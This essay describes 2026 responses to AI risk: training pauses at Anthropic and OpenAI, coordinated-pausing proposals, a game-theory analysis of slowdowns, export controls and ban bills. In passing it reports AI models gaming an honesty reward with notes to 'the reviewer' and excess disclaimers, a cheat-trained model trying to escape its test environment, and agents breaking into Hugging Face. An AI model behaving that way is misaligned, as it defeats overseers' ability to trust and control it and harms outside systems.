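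The head start lasted only nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Until then, defenders outside the programme had no access to Mythos Preview, though they could benefit from repairs to software they used. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of success because it doesn't show how many of them software makers repaired, or how many customers installed the repairs, before similar models became common.

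A restriction on release also does not reduce risks inside the company. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the model's documentation, Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February. Its own agents therefore had the model's abilities for six weeks before the company announced that those abilities were too dangerous to release.

### Slowing training

Problems that arise during training can get worse if training continues. In February, Anthropic noticed such problems in Mythos Preview during reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the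 model had learned these habits. If staff had noticed only after three months, they would have had to discard far more work or try to train the habits out.

By spring, Anthropic was creating practice tasks faster than it could check them. In April, it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month. It found faults in more than 10% of the tasks it was using and reinstated the faulty ones only after repairing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet certain criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

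Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. It deliberately trained a model on 80 practice tasks that allowed cheating, to test their effect. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the company's released models behaved much better. The experiment is good evidence that such tasks are harmful, but weaker evidence that the freeze helped, because Anthropic did not train a comparison model on the ordinary mixture of tasks from before the repairs. The freeze also did not address the problem that caused the company's own incidents, which happened during evaluations, not training.

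After those incidents became known in July, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built monitoring that could intervene as agents worked. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the company had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as its safeguards were followed. Most of the paused training had resumed by the end of August.

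After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each piece of work separately. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

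On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack in particular, though its written announcement listed the attack first among the causes. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and Axios reported on 26 August that some work remained paused.

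OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from each other, and to monitor all training and testing with tools for its most capable models. These changes improved containment, but OpenAI did not publish figures showing that the models behaved better afterwards. A month later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results in alignment tests, so the pause evidently had not fixed the models' behaviour, though it may have helped the company find the problem.

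Short pauses have a limited effect on the overall pace. At recent doubling times, even a six-week halt to all progress would leave the time horizon only about 20% shorter than without the halt, and the actual pauses stopped only part of the work.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January for its next generation of models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that no particular incident prompted it, and that the company will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough. The company had announced 20 days earlier that it had met its threshold for acceleration.

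Commercial pressure may matter less than companies fear. In August, *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) suggested that investors would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been listed when it paused. Anthropic was listed when it announced its own delay, and its shares rose 15.9% that day, though many things affect a single day's price.

### Proposals for a shared pace

The idea that a warning at one company should slow the others is older than these incidents. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme in five steps:

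1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. They analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or the law. In an expert survey that the paper cites, 93% of 51 respondents agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They agreed in principle, without having to say which capabilities were dangerous enough or give up revenue. The scheme also depends on tests that detect the danger. It would have worked much better for Astra, which OpenAI caught by testing, than for the message board.

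In late July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders among the first signatories. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the statement asks for preparations for a slowdown, not for a slowdown now. This made it easier to sign, but the signatures therefore do not show how many people would support a particular limit. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI laws went further and called on developers to set up a mutually agreed framework immediately.

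In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

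Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study these problems directly, but the voluntary pauses of 2026 gave them only weeks.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would hold back models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards. The law would also impose a "speed limit" on AI research automation. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. *Anthropic's next model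 slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety work.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models led to one that nobody could stop, the waits would add 84 days in total. He acknowledges that even this is generous, because it assumes that research stops during each wait, when in practice the company would go on using its previous model. If the new model would have made research 20% faster, two weeks without it would delay progress by only 2.3 days (14 − 14/1.2), or 14 days over six generations. The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90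 days would delay progress by 10 to 15 days per generation, or by 30 to 45 days if each new model doubled the speed of research. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when a slowdown would be most valuable.

### Why companies hesitate to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a common view among developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but no company can risk going first. A table with two companies shows the problem. The numbers are invented and stand for how good each outcome is for a company by its own standards.

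| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies prefer a joint slowdown to a race. But each gains a point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each instead of 3.

The problem is easier if the companies are frightened enough of the technology to see little value in winning. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2. Each company would then prefer to slow down if it expected the other to do the same. If *p* is the probability that the other company slows down, slowing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. Verification alone could then be enough, because each company only needs to be confident that the other will slow down.

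With the original numbers, verification deters cheating only if getting caught has a consequence. Suppose the two companies agree to slow down for 12 months, the payoffs apply every month, and each company will resume racing if it catches the other cheating. A company that keeps the agreement gets 36 points. One that cheats from the start and is caught after *m* months gets 4*m* + (12 − *m*), or 12 + 3*m*, which exceeds 36 only if *m* is more than 8. Quarterly inspections would therefore deter cheating. But if AI research automation made a secret lead worth 10 points a month, a company would gain by cheating if it went uncaught for more than about 2.7 months, and a quarterly inspection might come too late. An agreement therefore needs faster verification as AI speeds up research.

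Some promises are much easier to verify than others. An evaluator with access to a company's records could check whether staff had used a new model for research during its 14-day wait, but not whether the company had kept a promise to proceed only when models are adequately aligned, because, as Cotra argues, there is no settled way to measure alignment. She thinks companies should keep slowing down individually where their own safety work requires it, but she expects that lasting reductions in risk will probably need common technical standards enforced across the industry and internationally. Competitors that agree to limit their output may break competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants government support.

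In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some work without an agreement, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the dilemma. They may have done so because short pauses set them back only slightly, or because a serious incident would have harmed them more. A year-long pause would put a company much further behind. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

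### Government orders

A government can act within hours if it already has the legal power. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing national security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls for such a purpose. The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some hacking tasks. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

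Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm and shut off both models the same day, according to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2026). The government had barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and other users regained access the next day. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

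The order shows that governments can move quickly, but it was imprecise. It was aimed at one group of users, yet it removed a service from everyone for more than two weeks, including people who were using it for defence. Outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified this, because the government did not publish its evidence. Export controls are also the wrong tool for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, in which a company's own agents escaped from a test.

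Amodei argued in June for a system modelled on aviation, in which frontier models must pass technical tests before going on the market. Officials would then have less need for emergency orders. In August, US lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill for emergencies, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. A legal power to shut down a model works only if the company can find every running copy. In July, OpenAI did not know for days that its agents had broken into another company.

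The White House has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese company without anyone's instruction, Chinese officials might mistake the attack for a deliberate act by the US government. The hotline could help prevent retaliation, but only if the developer had already told the US government what its agents were doing.

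### A ban, or resilience first

Some critics think all these measures rely too much on noticing danger in time. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

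The best argument for a ban rests on what happened in 2026, when companies missed warning signs, misread measurements and disagreed about whether they had crossed their own thresholds. If such a mistake could be irreversible, prohibiting the dangerous activity is safer than counting on stopping it at the last moment. Häggström holds the related view that companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger, whatever their competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while leading the field also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

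Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He believes AI can be built safely, that its benefits are great, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. Lawmakers would also have to define the forbidden systems, which is at least as hard as defining a warning threshold. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill's definitions would criminalise AI that already exists. The narrower ban avoids some of this difficulty, but lawmakers would still have to distinguish dangerous automation from the ordinary use of AI to write research code.

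In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast it affects the world. They take AI research automation seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They want to reform institutions, and they call societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

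Resilience works even when nobody gives a warning. Hugging Face, for example, detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Repairing software protects against human criminals as well as AI agents, so the effort is not wasted if the forecasts are wrong. But the attack weakens the argument that slow adoption gives society time to adjust, because the model that did most of the damage had no customers and reached the outside world directly from a company's test environment.

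Better defences may be enough against AI agents that society can detect and expel, but not against AI that can defeat every defence. People who think such powerful AI is years away have good reason to strengthen defences first. Those who expect it by 2028 would also want a way to slow development, since hospitals and power companies cannot replace their computer systems in a year.

### Mistaken responses and rehearsed plans

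A hurried response can make things worse. When OpenAI paused work on its research systems, safety research also had to move to more secure systems, though the company gave it priority. While Anthropic paused outside hacking tests, evaluators learned less about its newest models. A developer that shuts down every agent might also disable the ones that protect its network. If officials order a shutdown over a false alarm, companies may resist the next order even if it is justified.

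Companies and governments can reduce these risks by practising their responses. A developer could plant a fake attack in its own systems on a Sunday and time how long staff take to notice it, find every agent involved and stop them. An afternoon's drill might have shown how slowly OpenAI's responders would stop the runs on 19 July. A joint exercise between Anthropic and the government might have shown that the company could not exclude foreign users without excluding everyone.

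A plan should also cover how the response ends, as OpenAI's premature restart on 7 July showed. Anthropic's exit criteria for reassigned teams are a better example because they specify in advance what must be true before normal work resumes. Emergency orders could instead expire after a few days unless officials renewed them with written reasons. Officials could then act on incomplete evidence, knowing that a mistaken order would soon lapse.
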